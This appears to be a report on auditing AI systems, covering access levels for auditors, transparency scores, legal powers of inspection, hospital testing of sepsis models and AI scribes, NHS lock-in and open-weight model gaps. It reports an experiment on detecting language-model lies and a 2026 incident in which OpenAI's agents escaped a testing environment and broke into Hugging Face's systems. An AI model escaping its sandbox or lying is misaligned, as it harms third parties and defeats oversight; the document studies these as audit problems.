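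*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls query-only access "black-box", full access to the weights "white-box", and access to documents, code and training data "outside-the-box". An auditor can have one kind without another. For example, OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API without giving them the weights, and a company could show an auditor its training records without letting the auditor run the model.

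Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets everything in the table except the documents, and needs nobody's permission to start testing.

### The case against query-only audits

When Casper and colleagues wrote, outside auditors tested the leading closed models almost entirely by sending prompts and reading the answers. Casper and colleagues objected that auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they have to guess where the faults are. For example, a summary tool might treat men and women alike except in files about chronic pain, and an auditor who tested no such files would pass the tool.

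Testers who can only query the system also cannot tell whether a gap in the summaries comes from the model or from a content filter, which would need different fixes. Asking the model for its reasons helps little, because language models often give explanations that do not match how they reached an answer. A developer that knows the test questions can also correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

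An auditor with access to a model's weights can examine its internal activations. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model flatters its users' political views. The auditor trains a simple classifier to predict, from those activations, whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics.

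This example does not apply well to the benefits office. A model has to register that the claimant is a woman in order to write "she", so the classifier would almost certainly succeed, but that would not show that the claimant's sex affects which diagnoses reach the summary. The auditor would also have to alter the internal numbers and see whether the summary changed. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting models are imperfect. Their paper reviews what different methods make possible and does not measure how many more faults auditors find with the weights.

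Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the system. Queries are easy to repeat, give evidence about the specific system and carry fewer risks than deeper access. Cen and Alur also argue that the results are sure to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this is true only if the provider gives the auditor the same answers as everyone else and does not change the system afterwards.

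Companies resist deeper access partly because an auditor could leak trade secrets or the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses on the company's computers, either remotely or in a secure room, without copying the model. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. When Google lobbied the European Union in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

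### Experiments on access

One early test was a game in which several teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. A team with the weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to an API did not. This supports giving investigators deeper access, but it does not show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, because the successful team had both.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied access more systematically. They trained small neural networks as auditors and changed how much of a model each auditor had access to, how many queries or examples it had, and its size, which stood in for computing power. Auditors with the least access received only the model's final answer. Those with more received its scores or probabilities, and then the numbers in one after another of the layers that process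 its input.

| Auditor's task | Models tested | Gain from deeper access | Gain from more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors |
| Detect a developer's false answers | 1,500 small classifiers | Accuracy score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Little beyond 100 queries, and none if the auditor sees only final answers |
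| Detect a language model's lies | Four open-weight models | Score rises by 0.13 with the first internal layer, then barely at all | Score rises by 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them |

The errors in the first task are on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other two tasks, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Deeper access adds little to the measurement of bias because bias is measured as the difference between a model's average answers for two groups, which an auditor can calculate from the answers alone. Suppose the benefits tool omits a diagnosis from 8% of women's files and 5% of men's. An auditor who tests 400 files from each group has a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points, which is larger than the 3-point difference, so chance could explain the result, and seeing the weights would not make up for the small sample. With 4,000 files from each group,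 the margin shrinks to about 1.1 points and the difference is clear.

Goyal and colleagues tested whether auditors could catch a dishonest developer. They imitated one by sometimes reporting a model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. They chose the substitute input so that the answer would look plausible. Auditors who saw only the yes-or-no answer did no better than chance, however many queries they made. Auditors detected the substitution more often when they could see the numbers inside the model, probably because those are harder to fake convincingly.

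In the experiment on lies, auditors given 3,000 example replies and no access to the model's internals scored 0.90. With access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92 with only 100 examples and 0.98 with 3,000. But the auditors had learned to recognise only one type of lie. When Goyal and colleagues tested other types, the average score for auditors with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and deeper access sometimes made the results worse.

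The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five numbers as input, so they were far simpler than a model that reads eighty-page claims. The experiments also did not cover fine-tuning or company documents. Still, they suggest that an auditor with a limited budget who is checking whether a tool treats two groups differently should ask for more test files and queries before asking for the weights. Inside access is more useful when the auditor has reason to distrust the answers.

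If the benefits office ran an open-weight model on its own computers, no provider could tamper with the answers, but an outside auditor would have to trust the office or run a separate copy.

### Open weights and undisclosed data

Downloading a model's weights does not show an auditor what text the developer trained it on. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, measures how much companies disclose about training data and other matters. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on their flagship models.

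A company can earn one point for each of 100 items. Of these, 34 concern the data, computing power and other resources behind the model, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use and effects. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time, then settled their disagreements. Companies could respond before the scores became final. Companies earn points for disclosure, so a company can score well by describing a poor practice.

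The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, but the 2024 and 2025 averages are not directly comparable because the researchers made many of the items stricter in 2025 and kept only nine unchanged.

Other evidence also points to a decline. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to report on themselves, down from 74% a year earlier. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, though the stricter items may account for part of that fall.

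The five developers of open-weight flagship models averaged 50 points and the eight developers of closed ones about 35. Without IBM, the open-weight average drops to 39. IBM and AI21 Labs together averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models were much more influential, averaged only 30. Some of the companies' scores on four topics show where the gaps are.

| Topic (points available) | Alibaba, open | DeepSeek, open | Meta, open | IBM, open | Anthropic, closed | Google, closed | OpenAI, closed |
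|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about the model (4) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Size, content and availability of training data (5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Risks and how the company tested for them (5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| How people use the model (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta scored well on basic facts about their models, many of which anyone can learn by downloading them. Each earned only one point on training data, for disclosing the amount. An auditor could therefore examine every weight in Alibaba's Qwen 3 and still not know whether the medical text it was trained on was mostly about men.

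None of these three companies earned a point for information about use. They cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, but Alibaba and DeepSeek also run their own apps and APIs, so they must know something about how people use those. Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, disclosed more by publishing an analysis of a million conversations with Claude.

IBM's score shows that a company can release both the weights and detailed information about the training data. Its model was small, though, and cost about $10 million to build, far less than a frontier model. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses, so business customers may have more influence than the public. A hospital group or government department could refuse to buy a model unless its developer discloses the training data.

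No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model. A high score on a medical exam could therefore partly reflect questions the model had already seen.

Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher on the index, so its results partly measure willingness to take part. The index assessed models that were current in May 2025, and disclosures may have changed since. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and penalties for breaking its rules began on 2 August 2026. Wan and colleagues expect this to improve disclosure.

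### Permission to test

A researcher who tests a closed model through an API has to accept the provider's terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) argued that the rules companies use against misuse also discourage honest safety research. Some researchers fear that a provider will suspend their accounts or sue them for their tests. An automated system could easily flag a bias audit as suspicious, since the audit might involve thousands of nearly identical disability claims, some describing abuse or self-harm.

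Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises, which they called safe harbours. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits if they acted in good faith and reported faults responsibly. A technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a company that has promised not to sue could still end a study by closing the researcher's account.

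Companies have been more willing to help outside researchers with costs than to protect them from legal action. In the 2025 index, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta and the business software company Writer disclosed that they give outside researchers API credits. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they grant specialised access and roughly how many users have it. IBM disclosed its policy on legal action against good-faith testers, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI did not. Even when a company gives generous credits, it still chooses which researchers receive them and may leave out its harshest critics.

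A researcher who downloads an open-weight model doesn't need an account that the developer could close. The licence still applies, but the developer cannot watch the tests or stop them. This may be the clearest advantage of open weights for outside scrutiny. The advantage is smaller when a public body uses a hosted product that adds its own filters and instructions to the model.

### Who can demand access

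The European Commission can now compel a provider to open a model to inspection. Under the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider's documents are not enough to determine whether the model complies with the law, or to investigate serious risks across the EU. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026), the Commission has had these powers since 2 August. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

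Experts the Commission appoints work on its behalf, so the provider does not choose them or control what they report. The Commission can also question the provider and impose a penalty, which makes it an accountability forum in Bovens's sense. But a claimant or a hospital cannot order an evaluation, and the public may learn little from one. Wan and colleagues note that the Act requires few public disclosures from model developers. An evaluation of the underlying model might also miss a bias that comes from the benefits office's own instructions.

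The United States has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Microsoft and Amazon, through which many agencies get their models, did not sign it.

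The companies later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that they set no date for the auditors to finish. The deadline for hiring the auditors is also a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably check.

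Each company hires its own auditor and will presumably pay it. The companies aim to convene a board committee by the end of January to review compliance, so the auditors may report mainly to the board. None of the announced deadlines requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government. A board can discipline executives, but it answers to the company's owners rather than to people whose benefit claims the model helped to process. The accord focuses on safety, so the auditors may never examine bias in a benefits tool.

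An investigation in 2026 shows how narrow an audit can be even when a company lets outside auditors into its offices. OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Goyal and colleagues report that the only outside investigation was carried out by three researchers, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, which the evaluation group METR published in August.

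An audit can be reliable even when the company being audited pays for it. Listed companies pay the accountants who check their books, but in the United States those accountants must register with a public oversight board and follow its standards. Casper and colleagues point out that the law also restricts the accountants' conflicts of interest, and that regulators enforce these rules. The AI companies' auditors will start without an equivalent system. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House has considered making the accord binding. If it does, it could require auditors to publish their findings and list what the company refused to show them.

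## Surveys and validation studies in hospitals

Hospitals have an advantage over most outside auditors of AI because they find out what happened to their patients. If software predicts that a patient will develop a serious infection, the hospital can compare the prediction with the medical record a few days later, without needing the software's code or weights. Many hospitals do not check predictions this way, and the language-model tools hospitals have adopted in the past two years are harder to check than older tools.

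### How a model reaches the ward

Most US hospitals keep patients' files in an electronic record system from a company such as Epic, Oracle or Meditech. These companies can add AI features, such as a button that drafts a discharge summary, and hospitals also buy AI from other vendors. The most common generative tool is the AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. All of these vendors can rent a language model instead of building their own, often through a cloud company.

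A health-record company might draft discharge summaries with a closed model rented this way. The details depend on the contracts, but the powers would probably be divided as follows.

| Organisation | Has a contract with | Records it may hold | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Record company | Patient's file, signed summary | Whether staff use the tool, and some settings |
| Record company | Hospital and cloud company | Prompts, drafts, doctors' edits | Instructions to the model, and which model it requests |
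| Cloud company | Record company and developer | Exchanges flagged for misuse | Filters, hardware, versions on offer |
| Model developer | Cloud company | Training records, perhaps no prompts | New versions, retirement dates |

If an AI-generated summary leaves out a patient's new blood thinner, the hospital can complain only to its health records vendor, which may have to ask the cloud company whether anything changed. A hospital could ask for a contract that names the exact version of the model, requires notice before any change and gives the hospital copies of the unedited drafts. A large hospital group might get these terms, but a single rural hospital has little bargaining power.

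### What hospitals use and who supplies it

The best national figures come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association, a trade body. Until recently, it mainly measured predictive AI, which estimates the chance of an event such as a fall or a missed appointment and is usually much simpler than a language model. The US health department's technology office reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their record system in 2024 (ASTP, 2025).

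Generative AI has spread faster than predictive AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals, collected between April and October 2025. Of these, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. AI scribes were in use at 73% of hospitals, while 34% used AI to generate discharge summaries and 26% used it to summarise charts when patients moved between care settings.

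The 77% is not directly comparable with the 2024 rate, although Richwine and colleagues describe it as more than double. The 2024 figure of 31.5%, from Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, covered only tools built into the record system. On that narrower measure, use nearly doubled to 61% in 2025. Use of predictive AI built into the record system appears to have fallen from 71% to 57% over the same period. Hospitals are unlikely to have switched off so many tools in a year, so the drop may come from changes in the questions or in which hospitals answered. Only a little over half of hospitals responded each year.

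Among hospitals with generative AI, 85% had tools from an outside developer, 61% had tools from their electronic health record vendor and 29% had developed some themselves. Richwine and colleagues think "self-developed" mostly means adapting a commercial model, such as by writing prompts. Record vendors are strongest in tools for work done inside the record. Of the hospitals that used AI to draft messages to patients, 77% got the tool only from their record vendor. Of those with chatbots that patients use directly, 83% got them only from other sources.

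The survey asked who developed each tool but not which model it ran on. A hospital might therefore report three vendors that all rent the same model, and an outage or retirement of that model could affect every tool at once.

Health systems also favour suppliers they already have. In a 2025 survey of 233 health systems, 80% said existing vendors or their partners had a significant advantage over newcomers, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance*. Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*, which seems to describe the same survey, reports that 11% had no plans to invest in AI until their electronic health record vendor offered it. This preference could reflect lock-in, or the work saved by using a tool already connected to patients' files. Hospitals using Epic were about 20 percentage points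 more likely to have generative AI than similar hospitals with other record systems, and the survey doesn't show which explanation accounts for that gap either.

### Which hospitals test their tools

Paige Nong and colleagues used the 2023 survey to study local testing and published the results in Health Affairs in January 2025. Healthcare Dive and MedTech Dive reported that 61% of the hospitals in the study that used predictive models had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

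The 2024 figures look somewhat better. Everson and colleagues found that 66% of users had tested most or all of their predictive models for accuracy and 53% for bias, while 53% monitored most or all of them after installation. About 47% did all three, but a third did none of the three for most of their models. The two studies may have counted testing slightly differently, so the improvement could be smaller than it appears.

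Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that built their own models tested more often than those that used models from their health-record vendor. Hospitals with higher profit margins and those in larger systems also tested more often. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team suggested that other hospitals do not test for reasons including cost, a shortage of technical staff and a belief that nobody requires it.

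Smaller hospitals have lagged in both using and testing predictive AI. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used it, compared with 37% of independent ones, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025). The gap may be narrower for generative AI. Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, were about as likely as similar hospitals to use it. A small hospital can get an AI scribe from a vendor quickly but may still have nobody who can evaluate it.

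Small hospitals also have too few patients for some tests of their software. If a hospital treats 30 sepsis cases a year and its software detects 18 of them, the measured success rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The hospital would learn almost nothing about bias by splitting those 30 patients by sex or race. Such hospitals need to pool their results or rely on studies from elsewhere.

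The survey figures are also self-reported. The person who knows most about the hospital's computer systems fills in the form, and "evaluated for accuracy" could mean anything from a brief check to a careful study. ASTP found that three-quarters of hospitals named several entities as accountable for evaluating predictive AI. Each entity may run its own checks, or each may assume another has done the work, which is an example of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands.

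Neither the 2024 nor the 2025 study reports how many hospitals test generative tools. Everson and colleagues found that 40% of hospitals that did all three kinds of testing on predictive AI already used generative AI in 2024, compared with 61% of those that did only one.

### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can damage organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model was a fairly simple statistical formula, but it was proprietary, so hospitals depended largely on Epic's account of how well it worked.

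In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with patient outcomes in about 38,000 hospital stays. Their main measure was the probability that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At an alert level that Epic recommended, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all stays.

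Other hospitals got very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of the first version. Some hospitals therefore got roughly what Epic had promised, but a hospital had to run its own test to know whether it was one of them.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. They suggest the first version may have done badly partly because it used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a warning based on that order comes too late to help much. The new version uses a different statistical method, and a hospital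 can train it on its own past patients, as all four systems did.

The second version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. Epic staff told the researchers in an online meeting that the company's own figures for the second version were 0.83 to 0.86. This time Epic's figures were broadly right, though the results still varied a good deal. To compare the four systems, the researchers set each one's alert level so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

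| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Risk score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

At Michigan, about seven of every eight flagged patients did not develop sepsis. A hospital that needed Michigan's alert level of 14 but copied Emory's 37 would miss many more cases. The test also excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises that early scores are unreliable. The accuracy figures therefore do not apply to some of the patients who need treatment soonest.

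Hospitals had used the first version for about three years before the Michigan study, and the second for more than three years before Wong and colleagues published the first outside test of it at several health systems. Epic said that more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study found that it performed poorly. These studies show that hospitals relied on a warning system without knowing its error rate. They do not show how many patients were harmed, because they measured accuracy rather than deaths or delayed treatment.

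The researchers did this without Epic's code, because their hospitals had both the scores and the patients' outcomes. This agrees with Goyal and colleagues' finding that an auditor measuring a difference in errors gains more from extra data than from deeper access. In the 2026 study, the first version kept running silently in the background while the second sent alerts to staff, so the researchers could compare them on the same patients. A hospital could test a replacement language model in the same way before any doctor sees its drafts.

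*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that the first version's formula had fixed coefficients. The 2021 result therefore described the same model that other hospitals were running years later, which is also an advantage over a hosted language model.

### AI scribes are harder to check

A doctor's note is harder to check than a high sepsis score, which researchers can compare with whether the patient developed sepsis. The note contains dozens of statements, and the medical record cannot show whether they are right because the note is part of that record. Someone has to compare the note with a recording of the consultation, which the vendor or hospital may have deleted.

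Time is easier to measure than errors. A 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues in the medical journal JAMA examined how clinicians' time and number of visits changed at several sites that adopted AI scribes. A 2025 study by You and colleagues looked at burnout and the burden of paperwork. Saving time and reducing burnout and paperwork are good reasons to buy a scribe, but a tool can save time partly because doctors stop correcting its mistakes, so a hospital needs to measure errors as well.

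Other medical papers name models that have since been retired, and a study of a scribe may likewise describe a system that hospitals can no longer buy. The study therefore needs to give the model snapshot as well as the product's name. Models and products are easily confused, as in the national survey, which lists both GPT-4, a model, and Nuance DAX Copilot, a scribe product, as examples of generative AI.

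A hospital could run a local test by recording 300 consultations with patients' consent and having clinicians check each draft for wrong or missing medicines. At ten minutes a draft, the checking would take 50 hours. If 3% of the drafts had a serious error before a model change and 6% of another 300 had one afterwards, chance could still explain the difference. Detecting a doubling reliably would require a larger sample, which is another reason for hospitals to test together or for vendors to publish their own results.

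### When the vendor's supplier changes the model

Suppose the cloud company moves the health-record company's requests to a newer model, which starts leaving blood thinners out of discharge summaries. A doctor signs one of these summaries, and the patient misses doses and then has a stroke.

In the United States, the patient would probably sue the doctor and the hospital. Under malpractice law, the question is generally whether the doctor took the care a competent colleague would have taken, and a doctor who signs a summary without reading it would have a weak defense. The hospital could try to recover its losses from the record company, and the record company from its own supplier, but that depends on the liability terms in their contracts and on the evidence. If nobody kept the draft or recorded which model wrote it, the hospital would struggle to prove that a change caused the error.

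Regulators cover only parts of this chain. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes much administrative and record-keeping software, and some tools that support a clinician's decision and let the clinician check the reasoning, so the FDA will often not oversee a tool that only drafts notes. If a product is a medical device, its maker can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, and a significant change outside the plan may need a new review. The maker has to manage this even when the change comes from its supplier.

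The US health department issued a rule requiring companies with certified health record systems to give users information for evaluating AI tools, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists. This helps hospitals question their record companies, but the rule does not put the same duty on the developer of a model that a record company rents.

The European Union is extending liability further up the supply chain. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software as a product. Under the directive, an injured person can seek compensation from the manufacturer for a defect introduced by an update within its control, and sometimes from the maker of a faulty component. A patient would still need to show that the defect caused the injury, although courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can presume a defect in some cases.

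None of these rules guarantees that a hospital will hear about a model change before it affects patients. A contract could require 30 days' notice, time to test the new model and the option to keep the old one until testing ends. The health-record company can promise this only if its own supplier offers the same terms. A hospital with its own copy of an open-weight model would avoid surprise changes, but it would have no vendor to do the testing or share the blame.

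### The NHS contract with Palantir

A hospital that cannot get acceptable terms may want to change suppliers. England's National Health Service (NHS) has been considering this for its Federated Data Platform, which the American company Palantir supplies with several partners. *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?* (Powell, 2026) explains that the platform sits on top of existing computer systems and brings their data together, for example to help staff schedule operations. Because the platform is not a frontier model, the case is evidence about lock-in in health care but not about how language models behave.

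NHS England's contract with Palantir is worth up to £330 million over seven years. It began in March 2024, but NHS England committed to only the first three years and could use a break clause to leave in March 2027. MPs urged the government to use the clause and to build a replacement or find a British supplier, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector* (2026).

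NHS England's *Contract explainer* describes several protections against lock-in. The NHS can export its data at any time and owns the tools and data model it commissioned. The contract includes terms for moving to another supplier, and patients' main records stay in separate systems. However, Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the product the platform is built on, so a new supplier would probably have to rebuild some of the NHS's tools on different software.

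Officials were less definite about how long a move would take. According to the UK Parliament transcript of a June 2026 hearing, an MP asked NHS England's chief data officer, Ayub Bhayat, several times whether a new supplier could be in place by March 2027. He eventually said, "I do not have an answer to that." Later, the health minister Preet Kaur Gill said the NHS was not locked in and pointed out that the government had already left other Palantir contracts. Another official, Rob Thompson, said that such transitions take one to three years and that improvements to the platform would have to stop while its replacement caught up. Palantir's Louis Mosley had already said that using the break clause would "harm patient care", according to Digital Health's *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026).

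By November a government review had concluded that replacing Palantir within four months would be too disruptive, according to a Financial Times report cited in Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir's NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). Hegarty, whose employer Foxglove campaigns against Palantir's role in the NHS, called this nonsense in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir's NHS contract* (2026). He pointed to a clause that obliges the company to provide up to 24 months of support after the contract ends. He also questioned whether the NHS would lose much, because NHS England had admitted that it could not show "cause and effect" behind the platform's claimed benefits.

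On 16 November the UK government chose to extend Palantir's NHS contract by two years and end it in 2029. Stan (2026), in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, reports that formal procurement for a new contract will start in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. James Frith, a health minister, called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" but did not say whether Palantir could bid again. Palantir called the decision "good news for patients and for the NHS".

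The government plans to leave but says it needs two more years, which fits the definition of lock-in fairly well. Hegarty makes a good point about the contract's exit terms, but they did not prevent this. If Palantir had provided 24 months of support from March 2027, the NHS would have had until March 2029 to move, about as long as the extension gives it. Ministers may have preferred an extension because it lets the NHS keep developing the platform in the meantime.

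Part of the delay also comes from the NHS starting late. An 18-month procurement would have had to begin by September 2025 to finish before the break clause, and even then there would have been no time left to move the data. NHS England was still reviewing whether to leave when MPs questioned officials in June 2026.

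## Experiments comparing open-weight and proprietary models

A hospital or ministry worried about lock-in could run an open-weight model on its own computers, but it might have to accept worse results. On general tests in early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. In cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months. Comparisons on medical and government work often find little difference, though most tested models that are now outdated.

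### A gap measured in months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models by their scores on a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a closed model on public sale had scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and 93 days before Raschka's count on 3 December. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had scored 368.

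The gap calculated this way grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The calculation also leaves out private models, which may have reached the same scores earlier. An average over several months is steadier, and Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own general index.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has reported longer gaps for particular models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the Chinese company's model about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI had earlier put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the US frontier.

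Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared models on cybersecurity using an Epoch AI index, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found that the gap between open-weight and proprietary models depended on the length of the task. Its earlier tests had shown a gap of six to ten months.

| Open-weight model | Kind of test | Months behind | Measured by |
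|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American one | General | 6 | Raschka |
| GLM-5.2 | General | 6 | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | 7 | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 | Barry |

These figures don't measure how many more mistakes an open-weight model would make on a given job. Suppose the best closed model finds 97 of every 100 diagnoses in a set of medical letters, and the best closed model three months ago found 96. A benefits office would hardly notice the difference. But if models only learned this autumn to complete some long task reliably, a model three months behind might fail at it most of the time.

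The ranking also depends on the tests. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on a different Artificial Analysis index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both at 53.

### Diagnoses and radiology reports

In 2025 Thomas Buckley and colleagues at Harvard Medical School tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on 70 difficult diagnostic cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Researchers had earlier given the same cases to GPT-4. Llama's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 70% of cases, compared with 64% for GPT-4. Chance could easily explain this difference of four cases.

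Llama's training data might have included some of these published cases, so Buckley's team added 22 that appeared after that data ended. Llama's list included the right diagnosis for 73% of the new cases. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the main result, although the margin of error with 22 cases is about 19 percentage points.

Wolfrath and colleagues cite other medical studies in which open-weight models matched closed ones on particular tasks. Sandmann and colleagues (2025) tested two DeepSeek models on 125 patient cases and found that they did as well as GPT-4o and a Google model, and sometimes better. Nowak and colleagues (2025) found open-weight models competitive with GPT-4o at extracting findings from written chest X-ray reports. This test is closer to the benefits office's work, because the model only has to find an answer that is already in the text.

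Newer models have since outperformed all the models in these studies. When Buckley's study appeared, its open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, was less than a year old, while its closed model, GPT-4, was about two years old. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 for retirement in October 2026, after which other researchers could repeat only the Llama half of the comparison.

No similar comparison of the current leading models appears to have been published. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights have been available for only a month, which is less time than peer review usually takes. Medical researchers also study open-weight models much less than proprietary ones. Wolfrath and colleagues counted 2,466 papers that used GPT-4 and 193 that used DeepSeek-R1, the open-weight model used most often.

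The 2025 studies give hospitals good reason to include open-weight models when they test products. They do not show how any model would affect patients, because they used written cases, which are tidier than real medical files and contain only the facts someone chose to include.

### A Portuguese government chatbot

Since January 2025, Portugal's government website has had a chatbot that answers questions about more than 2,300 public services. A large technology company supplies it. When someone asks a question, the software finds relevant pages on the website and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer.

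In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) describe a competing chatbot they built at the University of Lisbon using the same website. It runs on the university's own computers. Its model, Gervásio 70B, is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training on Portuguese text. The team quantized the model's 70 billion weights, so a copy needs only about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory.

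The team wrote 146 questions, most of which had an answer on the website. The rest were off-topic or misleading, such as how to claim a refund for a tarot reading. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted three longer, chattier versions of each question, and the team chose one and edited it where necessary. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 5 by comparing it with a reference answer.

| System | Direct questions | Longer questions |
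|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with website pages | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Commercial chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
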